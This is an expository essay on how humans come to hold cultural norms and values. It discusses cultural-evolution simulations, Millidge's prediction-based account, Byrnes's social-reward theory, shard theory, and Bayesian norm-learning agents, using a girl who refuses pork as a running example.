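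The theory is less informative about any particular norm. A ban on pork might have lasted because neighbours enforced it, or because groups that kept it held together better. One would need historical evidence about those groups to find out which.

### An evolved psychology for norms

Chudek and Henrich argue that living among people who enforce norms eventually changed our genes, giving us motives to follow norms beyond calculation. People who quickly learned the local rules and followed them avoided punishment and had more children. This produced a norm psychology, a set of evolved abilities and motives for recognising, remembering and following norms, and for objecting when others break them. It includes shame and guilt, which push people to avoid or repair damage to their reputation, and pride in living up to a shared ideal. On this theory, children genetically inherit a general readiness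 to adopt norms, and their community determines which ones they adopt.

Turner's doubts about inborn concepts apply here too, since "norm" is an abstract idea. Genes could more easily make children sensitive to signs of a norm, such as an angry face or several adults doing the same odd thing.

Chudek and Henrich also try to explain why people internalize norms, or follow them for their own sake. They suggest that internalization protects people from short-term temptation and from misjudging whether they will get caught. As evidence, they cite brain-imaging studies in which cooperating or punishing in line with local norms activated the same reward circuits as receiving cash. This suggests that adults find following norms rewarding, but it doesn't show that they were born that way. Years of praise could have the same effect, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has a rival account that gives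 learning a much larger role. Chudek and Henrich's stronger evidence for an inborn readiness to adopt norms is that young children will enforce a rule after seeing someone follow it once.

### Models in which caring about norms evolves

People who care about norms for their own sake will sometimes obey when they could safely cheat, so it isn't obvious that evolution would favour them. *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) uses computer simulations to study this problem. The simulated people, or agents, can join in group projects and punish those who don't. At first the agents care only about material payoffs, but the ability to internalize norms can evolve.

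Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated the simulation in more detail. In its simplest version, an agent chooses the action with the highest utility, which is roughly:

utility = (1 − α) × material payoff + α × value the norm gives the action

α is genetic and measures how much the agent cares about the norm. Suppose that contributing to a project leaves an agent 0.3 worse off, and the norm gives contributing a value of 1. An agent with α = 0.1 gets 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.17 from contributing, so it doesn't contribute. An agent with α = 0.3 gets 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.09, so it contributes.

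Kido and Takezawa put their agents in groups of 16 for 40 rounds. Groups with more cooperation were more likely to survive and multiply, and within each group, agents with higher payoffs had more offspring. Half of each group then moved elsewhere. Every agent began with an α of 0.05 or less, and the simulation ran for 30,000 generations.

Under some norms, mostly those that placed a high value on punishing free riders, α rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 and more than 80% of agents cooperated. Norms that only promoted cooperation did much worse. When the norm gave cooperation the highest possible value and punishment a middling one, only about 3% of agents cooperated. This is probably because agents who care about contributing lose out to free riders, so selection within the group removes them. Agents who care about punishing lower the payoff from free riding for everyone, so even selfish agents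 start to contribute.

*Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) describes simulations with a similar result. Agents who internalized norms remained a small minority and didn't necessarily cooperate more than others, but under certain conditions they got other agents to cooperate much more. Gavrilets and Richerson usually found intermediate levels of internalization across the population, but some runs produced a few "oversocialized" agents who would make extreme sacrifices for their group and a few whom norms didn't affect at all. So these models don't predict that everyone in a society will hold its norms as values, even if nearly everyone obeys them.

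Kido and Takezawa found that conformity could also sustain cooperation when they assumed that people had already become fairly conformist for other reasons, such as learning what to eat. When they let conformity evolve from almost nothing, it stayed very weak. Conformist agents will also free ride if most of their group does, so the outcome depends heavily on how common cooperation is at the start.

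These results show that caring about norms could have evolved, given the model's assumptions. One strong assumption is that whole groups multiply according to how much their members cooperate. The simulations also don't explain where norms come from, because Kido and Takezawa chose the norm's content and kept it fixed for all 30,000 generations.

### What happens inside the learner

In these models, an agent with a high α starts out valuing whatever the norm prescribes, whereas a real child has to hear the rule, understand it and somehow come to care about it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that Gavrilets and Richerson's result assumes people can already learn norms by reinforcement. The model therefore assumes a process very like the one shard theory tries to explain.

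*How we learn social norms* acknowledges that it is unclear how people store a new norm. They might add it to their moral values, remember it as what most people do, or fall back on it when they are unsure. These possibilities predict different behaviour. For example, someone who refuses pork because most people around her do should be more willing to try it after moving to a country where most people eat it than someone who thinks eating it is wrong.

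Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, distinguishes several ways of relating to a rule. A driver who loves speed may obey the limit only because she fears a fine, and will speed up where she knows there are no police. A historian may know all the norms of ancient Sparta without wanting to follow any of them. Neither has internalized the rules. Someone can also deliberately adopt a rule, such as not drinking alcohol, but Kelly suspects that this depends on rather different psychological mechanisms than internalization does.

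Kelly then asks where the motivation to follow an internalized norm comes from. It might come from basic emotions such as disgust and anger, from a wider range of sources that includes desires and the urge to imitate, or from more general good and bad feelings. In each case the motivation would come from something other than the norm itself, which shard theory could accommodate fairly easily. Kelly also considers whether humans have a distinct motive to follow norms as such. That would be harder to reconcile with the 2022 version of shard theory, though one could add the motive to the list of inborn rewards. Kelly doesn't choose between these views, and says nobody has yet made a convincing case for the distinct motive.

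Concern for reputation is another reason to be careful about inferring values from obedience. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) describes an economic model by Akerlof in which people who break a norm lose reputation, and lose more when more people believe in the norm. Believers also feel uncomfortable about breaking it. In this model, people may obey a norm they privately reject, and the norm can survive even though it leaves them worse off. A village might keep a rule that hardly anyone values if each person assumes the others sincerely believe in it.

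### Do people really copy norms?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people reconstruct ideas more than they copy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of eating a friend's sponge cake and then baking a similar one from a recipe you already know, without having seen your friend's. Likewise, a girl who hears "we don't eat pork" has to work out what the rule is about. She might decide that pigs are dirty, while her brother decides that God forbids it. Both children then refuse pork, but they don't hold quite the same value because their reasons differ.

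Sperber and others use "attractors" to mean the forms that ideas tend to settle into as people reconstruct them. For example, if most people are easily disgusted by meat, rules about meat may drift towards disgust however they begin. Part of a norm's content would then come from the learners' own minds, and their earlier rewards could influence that part.

Henrich and Boyd reply that a community can preserve a practice even if individuals copy badly. In their model, learners often make mistakes, but conformist bias keeps the most common version common. This works well when people make different mistakes, but if most of them make the same one, the mistaken version may become the most common, and conformity will then help it spread. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, argues that the two approaches are compatible, since one can study both how minds reshape ideas and which of the resulting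 versions spread.

Shared feelings don't turn into norms by themselves, however. A popular explanation of the incest taboo is that people have an inborn sexual aversion to anyone they grew up with. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, objects that the taboo is about siblings, not childhood companions. The taboo also applies to everybody, whereas the aversion concerns only one's own conduct. Cultural-evolution theorists are therefore right to treat how a private feeling becomes a public rule as a separate problem.

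### Who gets to make the rules?

Another objection is that people often have no choice about which norms to adopt. If a ruler can order a whole population to change its religion, it matters little whom its members would have preferred to copy. Cofnas, drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, argues that morality began with this kind of imposition. From at least the early Middle Paleolithic, he argues, coalitions of the majority controlled human bands and deliberately imposed rules that served the common good. Cofnas concludes that existing models of how morality evolved rest on false premises, though the models may still apply to things like tools.

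Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, give a less benevolent account, in which rules largely reflect how much power different self-interested parties have to enforce them. They think researchers never properly worked out what happens within groups, and so relied too heavily on competition between groups to explain rules.

Modellers can respond by adding power to their models. *Authority matters* allows that norms may serve either society as a whole or its powerful members, and some of the newer models that Gavrilets and colleagues review include pressure from authorities. This saves the modelling approach, but modellers must then accept that copying biases don't explain everything. But power better explains why people first obeyed a rule than why their great-grandchildren cherish it. Children born after a forced conversion grow up among adults who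 nearly all practise the new religion, and the conformist rule describes their situation quite well. Cofnas adds that rules that frustrate many people's strong impulses tend to be less stable, because people resist them.

If norms often come from the powerful, a child's refusal of pork, or her belief that women should obey their husbands, might trace back to somebody else's interests. She could have learned it from hugs, copying or stories, just as she would have if the rule had arisen for everyone's benefit.

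### How much does "selection" explain?

Some critics think the language of evolution adds little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fracchia and Lewontin argue that it leaves out power and the particular history of each society, which they see as the real causes of cultural change. If a norm spread because people noticed it, understood it and chose it for reasons that depended on their history, then "selection favoured it" may just be a vaguer description of that history.

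Henrich likes to use the example of the Tukanoan people of Amazonia to show that people can inherit an effective procedure without understanding it. The Tukanoans make bread from poisonous manioc tubers, and they wait two days before they consider the manioc ready to cook. Lewens answers that blind copying can't explain how anybody arrived at this procedure, and that we also need people's own judgement and, in this case, their taste for fermented food to explain it. Lewens notes that Darwin also used selection sparingly. Darwin thought competition between tribes had helped extend kindness beyond the family, but he explained the later improvement of moral rules by language, experience and reasoning.

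This is a fair criticism of loose talk about selection, but not all the models depend on that word. The conformist rule is used to calculate what happens when many people learn in a certain way, and the result is easy to miss when studying individuals. The same is true of the finding that punishment can stabilise a useless norm. The criticism is stronger against claims that a particular norm exists because it helped a group succeed, since these need evidence about actual groups.

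### Pope and Kulveit on what culture is

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope treats culture mainly as a way to keep knowledge from being lost when people die. He compares it to knowledge distillation, in which engineers use one neural network's outputs to train another. Once people could build on what their grandparents knew, their abilities could grow very quickly without any sudden improvement in their brains.

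Kulveit points out in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that about 10% of the neurons in certain areas of the monkey brain are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity for imitation, and uses it to support the reply that other animals also pass on what they learn. This inference from brain cells to culture is speculative, but it raises the question of why monkeys have so little culture if a lack of capacity was the only obstacle.

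In Kulveit's alternative, the second evolutionary search began when ideas started to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. The search could continue after the people involved had died, and it found fire, language and trade. To show how this differs from extra capacity, Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string gives our ancestors magical powers. They could have had all the capacity they needed for ages and still lacked the string. A more realistic comparison is an old telephone line, which can carry far more information over the same wire once there is a modem at each end.

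Jacob Cannell objected that Kulveit was missing the main point, which is that knowledge can accumulate only if each generation passes on enough to make up for what is lost through death, and that only symbolic language made this possible. Kulveit answered that language supports the opposite view, because it is more like new software than more data. Pope mostly reposted earlier replies and didn't want to argue further, so they never settled whether culture is "just more data". The two ideas seem partly compatible, since a search across many brains requires a way to keep the results, and people who can pass on knowledge will end up comparing and selecting ideas whether or not they mean to.

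Pope's argument is about capabilities and applies less easily to values. Experience often corrects mistaken knowledge. For example, people who prepare nardoo badly get ill, so a bad recipe has trouble spreading. There is no equally direct test for whether eating pork is sinful or revenge is honourable. Values like these can spread because prestigious people hold them, because neighbours punish dissent, or because they help one group defeat another. Parents may therefore pass on values that never benefited them.

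Culture may also have changed what genetic evolution selected for by changing how people had to behave to survive, as a reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out. Chudek and Henrich's theory is a detailed version of this idea. If they are right, human reward circuitry is partly a product of culture, and one can't cleanly separate inborn rewards from the effects of past norms.

None of this refutes Pope's claim that a child's learning process, reward circuitry and environment are enough to explain her values, because the norms around her are part of her environment. But predicting what her grandchildren will value also requires predicting the norms they will grow up with, and knowing how norms spread helps with that. Pope thinks most current AI models get their values largely from their training data, and similarly worries that a system that kept refining its own data could gradually move away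 from human values, even if each round of training worked as intended.

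## Values learned by predicting what people say and do

The girl at the party had to learn her community's rule about pork and then come to care about it. Models of cultural evolution mostly assume this process, and Pope and Turner list it among the things they don't try to explain. In 2023 Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, suggested how it might happen. He accepts much of shard theory, including the idea that reward builds up a person's habits piece by piece, but he thinks people acquire most of their values from their culture, largely by learning to predict what others say and do. He warned that the proposal goes well beyond the evidence and is almost certainly wrong in many details.

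### From hearing a rule to wanting to follow it

The process begins with self-supervised learning. A child's brain constantly predicts what people will say next, and people often talk about right and wrong when they praise, gossip, complain or teach their children. A child who has the concept of greed can better predict what her aunt will say when her cousin takes the last slice of cake. She forms concepts like greed and honesty for much the same reason she forms the concept of a dog. At this point she could describe what her family considers shameful without caring about any of it herself.

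Reward then attaches liking or dislike to these concepts. Prediction has already taught her brain to sort actions into those that people will call good and those they will call bad, so reward can attach to "good" and "bad" rather than to thousands of separate actions. Some of the liking and dislike comes from praise and scolding, and some comes from language, because a word like "right" already has pleasant associations when she hears someone apply it to something new.

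Liking also spreads to nearby concepts. Millidge thinks the brain represents concepts roughly as a language model does, as positions in a space with many dimensions, where related things are close together. Here is a version with invented numbers and only two dimensions. "Dirt" is at (1, 0), and the girl's feeling about it is −1. "Family dinner" is at (0, 1), and her feeling about it is +1. A simple rule that fits both is:

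feeling = second coordinate − first coordinate

"Pork" starts at (0.2, 0.4), so she mildly likes the idea of it, at +0.2. After years of hearing her relatives mention pigs and filth together, her brain has moved pork to (0.8, 0.1), and her feeling about it is −0.7. Her feeling changed because prediction moved the concept, not because anyone punished her over pork. The rule that turns positions into feelings, which came from earlier rewards and punishments for other things, stayed the same.

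Millidge uses this to explain why political opinions cluster. Someone who likes a party's view on taxes keeps hearing it alongside the party's view on farming, and comes to like the farming view too, even though neither implies the other. Propaganda works similarly, by repeatedly mentioning one thing alongside another that people already love or hate. Millidge doesn't think a brain could easily avoid this. Nobody has time to find out from experience whether each new thing is good, so people have to generalise from things that seem similar.

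The girl's dislike of pork can affect what she does in at least two ways. One is through planning. She can ask herself what a good daughter would do at this party, and her brain can answer much as it would finish a sentence, without working out the consequences of every option. The other is through feedback from the cortex to the brain regions that release dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals. Older parts of the brain also send signals to these regions, but the cortex's input means that the thought of having kept the rule could itself become rewarding. Millidge suggests that this feedback is useful for correcting crude inborn reactions, as when someone recognises that a snake is only a photograph. But it would also allow a brain to train itself to pursue things like justice, which no sense organ can detect.

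This account covers some of what the 2022 version of shard theory leaves out. Suppose the girl reads as an adult that pigs are about as clever as dogs. Her brain moves "pig" closer to "dog", and her horror at the thought of eating a dog extends to all pigs, including those she has never seen. She has changed her values by reading, with no new reward. The account also helps explain why Masha, an atheist, still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Millidge thinks habits of thought form slowly through reinforcement, so they can outlast the beliefs that once justified them.

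### When culture has the most influence

Millidge thinks culture guides people most when primary (inborn) rewards are sparse. A starving or freezing person gets strong, frequent signals about what to do next. Most people in rich countries are usually fed, warm and safe, so these rewards give them little help in deciding whether to become a nurse or learn the cello. On this view, they ask what they should do instead of what they need to do, and they answer with whatever they have learned to associate with "should", mostly from their culture. Cultural roles should therefore be powerful in comfortable times and start to collapse when they threaten people's basic needs.

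The ban on pork seems to fit, since many people who keep it would presumably break it to avoid starving. But Jewish and Islamic law both allow this, so a starving person who eats pork may still be doing what her culture taught her. Fasting is a harder case for Millidge. Every year many people go without food all day for religious reasons, even though hunger is just the kind of signal he expects to override norms. He could answer that a day's hunger is mild, and he does say that people usually follow a mixture of social roles and primary rewards, which often conflict. But the claim is hard to test unless we know how strong a primary reward has to be before it overrides a norm. It also seems to imply that norms influence very poor people less than rich ones, which would be surprising.

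### Is status a primary reward too?

Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain influenced both Millidge and shard theory, doubted that rewards become sparse. Someone who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress her friends, and Byrnes puts this in the same category as wanting to eat when hungry. In his theory, other people's approval is an inborn reward. On this view, comfortable people do what their culture admires because being admired is rewarding, not because they lack rewards.

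Byrnes thinks the drive for status also explains why people's ideals are tidier than their behaviour. He borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which someone finds the thought of studying Swahili rewarding but the studying unpleasant, so they keep intending to study and never do. Ordinary desires come from hundreds of sources, such as hunger, sex and laziness, but according to Byrnes, our desires about which desires to have come disproportionately from the drive for status, so they are simpler and more consistent.

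Millidge agreed that gaining status is a primary reward even for people who have everything they need. But he doubted that it directly explains most human behaviour, because people have to gain status by living up to whatever those around them value, so the same drive might make one person a monk and another a banker. Byrnes accepted this and gave his own integrity as an example. Social drives and the situations he had been in led him to think that acting with integrity was good. He now feels some motivation to do so even when he is certain that nobody would catch him doing otherwise, although that motivation isn't always enough.

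They therefore seem to agree that culture supplies much of the content of human values. But if status is always rewarding, Millidge's explanation of when culture takes over is doubtful, because a well-fed person still has a strong primary reward to pursue. A better explanation may be that hunger and cold leave people little choice about what to do, whereas the local culture determines nearly everything about how people pursue status.

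Byrnes also saw no reason to give words a special role. Many words have two meanings, and people can easily value one and not the other. Some people struggle to put their values into words, and people differ in how much they talk to themselves in their heads. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which he thinks mostly line up with language because language helps to shape them. This broader definition answers the objection but weakens the original claim, because people can form abstract concepts partly from their own experience. A child can form a concept of fairness from years of sharing toys with her brother, and some of its content would then come from that experience rather than from what other people told her.

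### Whose interests do learned values serve?

Jan Kulveit, who had argued that culture involves a second evolutionary search, liked Millidge's project but disagreed with much of its answer. He argued that evolution had to give people drives for reproduction and status as well as for food, and that these don't switch off in comfortable surroundings. Older systems that monitor the body also keep supplying rewards. In his view, rewards steer what the brain learns about, so it doesn't build a neutral picture of the world and add values afterwards. Millidge accepted part of this last point. He thinks the brain builds its picture mostly through prediction, but what people want affects what they pay attention to, and so what they learn to predict.

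Kulveit's more unsettling objection is that values learned from language may be whichever ones spread best. An idea can spread without being good for the people who repeat it. Kulveit thinks such ideas can take over a deeper drive, which then helps them spread. For example, members of a movement might teach a compassionate person their analysis of how to help and persuade her that the most compassionate thing she can do is recruit more members. She would sincerely describe her values in the movement's terms, and someone who studied only what she said would miss the compassion underneath.

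Millidge agreed that this happens, but said it isn't necessarily bad. In his view, any goal that comes from outside has to draw on a motivation the person already has, so a charity that feeds the hungry must use compassion in the same way. He also pointed out that drives such as the desire for status help determine which values spread. He seems right about the mechanism, but it gives us no way to judge which values to trust. A person who learned her values by prediction would learn a movement's self-serving doctrine as easily as a wise one if the people around her repeated it often enough.

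Alex Turner responded to a short version of Millidge's argument by asking for examples. Justice and packages of political views are candidates, but they don't clearly distinguish the theory from shard theory, because most people have also often been praised for being fair and for agreeing with their friends. A more useful example would be a value that someone picked up from other people's talk and that no approval or disapproval had ever reinforced. Such cases are hard to find because, as with the girl who copied her brother, we can't be sure that the person got no reward.

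### What Pope already accepts

Pope's view is closer to Millidge's than the juice example suggests. In the 2023 AXRP interview, Pope said that most human thinking comes from learning to predict, with a small amount of reinforcement learning to direct it. He also said that values can be preferences between plans or expectations about plans, which affect which plans occur to a person in the first place. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building will probably think first of firefighters carrying her out. He won't think of an explosion that throws her body into the street, although that would also get her out.

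Such expectations can come from prediction alone, so culture can influence values through them without reward. They also affect how people see the rest of nature. If an experimenter punished groups of beetles for breeding too quickly and asked people how the beetles would evolve, Pope thinks many would guess that the beetles would nobly restrain themselves. That guess is wrong as biology, but it matches how the people guessing would like a person to behave.

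Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that what comes to mind also depends on what is easy or familiar, which often has nothing to do with values. Pope answered that the difference between values and these other influences is partly social. People tell each other which preferences they want each other to have, and this feedback affects which parts of their own thinking they endorse. For example, someone who programs better in Python than in JavaScript probably wouldn't mind a pill that reversed that, but would mind a pill that stopped them from being a good person. On Pope's account, then, other people help decide which of our wants we call our values.

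Pope's account of reflection is also similar to Millidge's idea of feedback from the cortex. Parts of the brain learn to judge a person's own thoughts and reward or discourage them before anything shows in behaviour. Someone who notices herself thinking rudely about a colleague may correct herself even though nobody else could know.

Pope seems less comfortable with cases where abstract values control simple wants. Filan told him that he was vegan, though not because he disliked the taste of meat. Pope suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry in their moral beliefs, so they may start with a principle about people and extend it to animals. But he thought Filan was unusual in letting such thoughts decide what he ate. Pope seems to underestimate how often abstract values decide what people eat, since many people keep religious food laws.

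Like Turner, Pope points out that blind people have much the same moral values as everyone else, and he takes this as evidence that people can learn morality from many kinds of input. The similarity also fits Millidge's view particularly well. Blind people hear the same conversations as their neighbours, so we should expect them to have similar values if people learn values mainly from what others say. The similarity is harder to explain if the sight of smiling faces supplies much of the reward.

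### Learning norms by watching

Researchers can study how much a learner could pick up by observation by building simulated learners. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) puts simulated agents in a small world with apple orchards, private territories and a river. Eating an apple gives an agent a reward of 1, and each action reduces its reward by 0.01. Apples grow back more slowly when the river is dirty, so everyone benefits if somebody cleans it. The agents look like cleaners, farmers or "egalitarians", and some norms apply only to one of these roles.

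A new agent starts with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each a 5% chance of being real. It assumes that everyone follows the same norms while otherwise pursuing their own interests, so it takes notice when someone passes up an easy gain. It then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which one can write as:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this action if the norm exists ÷ chance if it doesn't)

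Suppose a learner sees an agent walk past an apple on a neighbour's land. In this invented example, the agent has an 80% chance of walking past if a norm forbids taking the apple, and a 10% chance if no norm does. Each sighting therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by eight. The learner's belief in the norm rises from 5% to about 30% after one sighting, 77% after two and 96% after three, which is above the 95% at which the learner in the first experiment starts to obey.

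In that experiment, the learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned by trial and error had needed millions. It did badly with a norm that obliged farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such norm. On average it found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the false ones were variants of real norms, and others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move about when it was that dirty and inferred that moving was then forbidden. A child whose family never happened to eat rabbit could similarly infer that eating it was forbidden.

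Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a "child" that had the same role but knew none of the norms. A prohibition on taking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations, such as the cleaners' duty to clean the river, didn't reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, and the whole group eventually forgot them.

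This doesn't show that duties are always harder to pass on than bans. The bans applied to everyone, so a child could learn them from all five of the other agents. The duties applied to particular roles, and each role had only two agents, so a child could learn its own duties from just one other. Every ten steps, the agents also chose again which norms to follow, with a probability that depended on how strongly they believed in each, so they sometimes gave up on a duty halfway through and left the next generation with less to observe. The result does suggest that a community can easily lose a norm that few people practise in view of others. The loss would be less likely if parents could tell their children about the norm, but these agents couldn't talk.

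Norms also appeared in groups that began with none. Three learners tried out possible norms, took each other's behaviour as evidence and gradually agreed, without any punishment. Many of the norms they settled on were useless, such as never moving while facing east. This gives some support to Kulveit's worry, because learners who assume shared rules exist can create and maintain rules that benefit nobody.

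### Can prediction alone make anyone care?

The agents obey the norms they infer because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built them to. An agent gains 1 from eating an apple and loses 1 for breaking a prohibition it believes in. A forbidden apple is therefore worth 1 − 1 − 0.01 = −0.01, so the agent leaves it alone. Without the penalty for breaking norms, the same apple would be worth 0.99, and the agent would take it even though its beliefs about the norm were unchanged. The simulation explains how a learner might find out what the norms are, but it assumes the motivation to follow them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge this, and remark that motivation is less of a problem for machines because engineers can often build in the motivation to comply.

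People can also know norms without caring about them, like Kelly's historian of Sparta, or a con artist who has to predict accurately what his victims consider honest. Prediction alone doesn't make people care in Millidge's account either, because some reward has to come first. In the two-dimensional example, if nothing had ever been pleasant or unpleasant for the girl, all her feelings would be zero, and moving pork closer to dirt would change nothing. But a little reward may be enough. If a few early experiences make "good" attractive and "dirty" repulsive, prediction can extend those feelings to hundreds of things that nobody ever rewarded or punished.

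Prediction might still guide behaviour without any feeling. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that people may do something because the alternatives never occur to them. Someone who grew up where nobody eats insects never thinks of eating them, so she has no temptation to resist. A learner could also do whatever it predicts someone in its position would do, as a language model does when it continues a story about a devout character. Both count as values under Pope and Turner's broad definition, but most people would want some sign that the person cares before calling them values.

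Temptation might show whether someone cares about a rule or has only learned to predict that people follow it. Suppose the girl is alone and hungry, and somebody has left a ham sandwich on the table. If she has only learned that people like her don't eat pork, eating it would surprise her, but she would have no reason to feel guilty. If she cares about the rule, she should feel uneasy even though nobody will find out. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that people might infer the norms and acquire the motivation to follow them by reinforcement. This fits Millidge's account and Byrnes's description of how he came to value integrity. Young children will enforce a rule after seeing someone follow it once, before they could have been rewarded for following it themselves. That could still fit the suggestion, because by that age they had already had years of praise for following other rules and may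 have learned to care about rules in general.

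## Social approval as a reward: models that join the two accounts

If reinforcement makes children care about the norms they have learned to predict, other people probably supply much of that reinforcement. Alex Turner made this point in the comments on the 2022 shard theory essay. A reader had argued that people stay cooperative because they have to heed feedback from those around them, and doubted that this would hold for a much more powerful being. Turner answered that feedback matters because the brain probably turns it into reinforcement events, which make the person slightly more considerate, and that the balance of power isn't the important part. On this view, the hug the girl got for refusing pork shaped her values through the same process by which juice shapes a baby's.

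Another reader objected that people can get approval by deception. A girl who hides a ham sandwich and then gets a hug for keeping the rule may learn to hide sandwiches. The reader suspected that this is manageable among humans mainly because people can't reliably deceive each other. Turner replied that if shard theory is true, processes of this kind are the only ones known to have produced human values. That may be right, but the same processes have also taught many people to deceive others skillfully.

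Turner's answer also doesn't explain why a frown is unpleasant in the first place. Another person's opinion of you is abstract, and Turner had argued that genes can't easily attach rewards to abstract concepts.

### Approval as an inborn reward

Steven Byrnes told Millidge that other people's approval is an inborn reward. He has since proposed that this reward comes from a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old parts of the brain, that responds to how other people seem to feel. In *Social drives 1*, he sorts the circuit's rewards by whether you see someone as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you.

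| | They are thinking about you | They aren't thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval reward: it feels good if they like you and bad if they don't | Sympathy reward: it feels good if they are happy and bad if they suffer |
| **Enemy** | Provocation reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them | Schadenfreude reward: it feels good if they suffer |

"Friend" here includes people you admire from a distance. The rewards are stronger when the other person makes you more alert, which roughly tracks how important they seem to you. This could explain part of what cultural-evolution theorists call prestige bias. Thirteen-year-olds copy the clothes and opinions of seventeen-year-olds, whose approval matters to them, and ignore or even flout those of forty-year-olds. Byrnes thinks most rebels also follow norms, but get them from elsewhere, such as film characters.

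Byrnes gets round the problem of inborn concepts by starting with the senses. Eye contact, for example, makes people more alert, and genes could plausibly specify a reaction to it. The brain also uses much the same concept of "happy" for itself and for others, so a reaction that began in face-to-face meetings can spread to similar situations. People can then enjoy a compliment on an internet forum from someone they have never seen.

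Nobody has identified these neurons. Byrnes guesses they are among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied yet. For now, the main support for the theory is that it explains a lot of familiar behaviour, and the same was true of shard theory's explanation of Milgram.

### When nobody is watching

In Byrnes's theory, a learned desire lasts only as long as rewards keep supporting it. The girl's refusal of pork should therefore fade after she moves to a city where nobody cares what she eats, unless something continues to reward it. Byrnes answers that thoughts alone can trigger rewards.

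The thought of a spider can be unpleasant in itself, just as the thought of a dangerous man can set off the body's fear response. If only the sight were unpleasant, you could make yourself feel better by closing your eyes, and you would soon learn not to worry about hidden spiders. Byrnes proposes that the thought produces a real negative reward each time, which keeps this from happening.

Similarly, when the girl imagines her mother's disappointment, she feels a weaker version of what she would feel if her mother were actually disappointed. The feeling doesn't stop at once even if she is certain her mother will never find out. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may also stay anxious, despite knowing the spider can't get out.

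Byrnes explains pride in the same way. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans gets a small reward when she puts on a pair, because she briefly imagines her friends seeing her. He suspects many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. He noticed himself doing it after someone important to him praised one of his blog posts. He wanted to reread the post immediately, and realised he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

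This habit would also explain why, as Byrnes told Millidge, the drive for status so strongly influences which desires people want to have. Thoughts about yourself usually include some idea of how you look to others, so these thoughts feel better when they fit what others admire. If someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone, and her friends admire the outdoor life, she will tend to think of walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit. If Byrnes is right, the ideals that people endorse should follow their culture more closely than their everyday wants do.

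Approval has less influence on people who stop paying attention to those who give it, or who come to see them as unimportant or as enemies. The theory therefore seems to make a testable prediction about two women who grew up with the ban on pork and now live abroad. The one who still loves her family should keep refusing pork for a long time, while the one who left after a bitter quarrel should come to feel less bound by the rule, even though she had the same training and remembers it just as well.

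### Who punishes first?

A reader of Byrnes's theory pointed out that it explains following norms better than enforcing them. If people admire honesty, being honest will earn their approval. But punishing a liar earns approval only if others see the punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. In a group that had never punished lying, nobody could have learned to see it that way, so nobody would have this reason to start. Sympathy for victims could explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

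Byrnes answered with a two-step model that begins with ordinary conflicts. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her a little more as an enemy and gets angry with her. After seeing many such quarrels, everyone learns that people who are angry with someone usually dislike what that person is doing.

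People can then use this pattern to win approval. For example, Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. When Ella lies, Carol gets angry with her and expects Doris to conclude that Carol values honesty too. This would work equally well if Doris cared about baggy jeans instead, so the explanation also covers anger at harmless offences.

The reader found the model plausible but wanted to know more about what makes someone seem like an enemy. Byrnes admits he hasn't worked this out in detail. The answer still removes the circularity, because the first quarrels don't depend on anyone's approval.

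### Norm psychology as something people learn

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) explains norm enforcement more simply. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and find surprises unpleasant, and people are less friendly when they feel bad. A child who has always seen her family eat with forks may therefore be cross with a visitor who uses his fingers, without having any idea of a rule.

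Heyes offers a similar explanation for young children who enforce a rule after seeing someone follow it once. In the experiments, they protest when a puppet handles an object differently from an adult they have just watched. Heyes suggests that they protest because they miss the familiar result and have learned that words like "No!" and "Stop!" change what others do. One could test this by first rewarding the children for doing the opposite of what the adult does. If Heyes is right, they should then protest when the puppet copies the adult.

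Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since lying is common and people still condemn it. Heyes thinks general processes of this kind account for early norm-following and enforcement, and that children later learn to think explicitly about what others expect, allow and forbid. Heyes calls this way of thinking a cognitive gadget, which children build from general abilities, such as reasoning and understanding other minds, by talking and interacting with other people. It lets them interpret a vague bad feeling as guilt, or their annoyance at someone as righteous anger.

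Some evidence suggests that conversation and culture affect this development:

- Children who often use words like "must" and "should" tend to have parents who do.
- Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but can find it if they explain the story to an adult.
- Children in China start to favour people who have helped others at about three, compared with about five in Germany.

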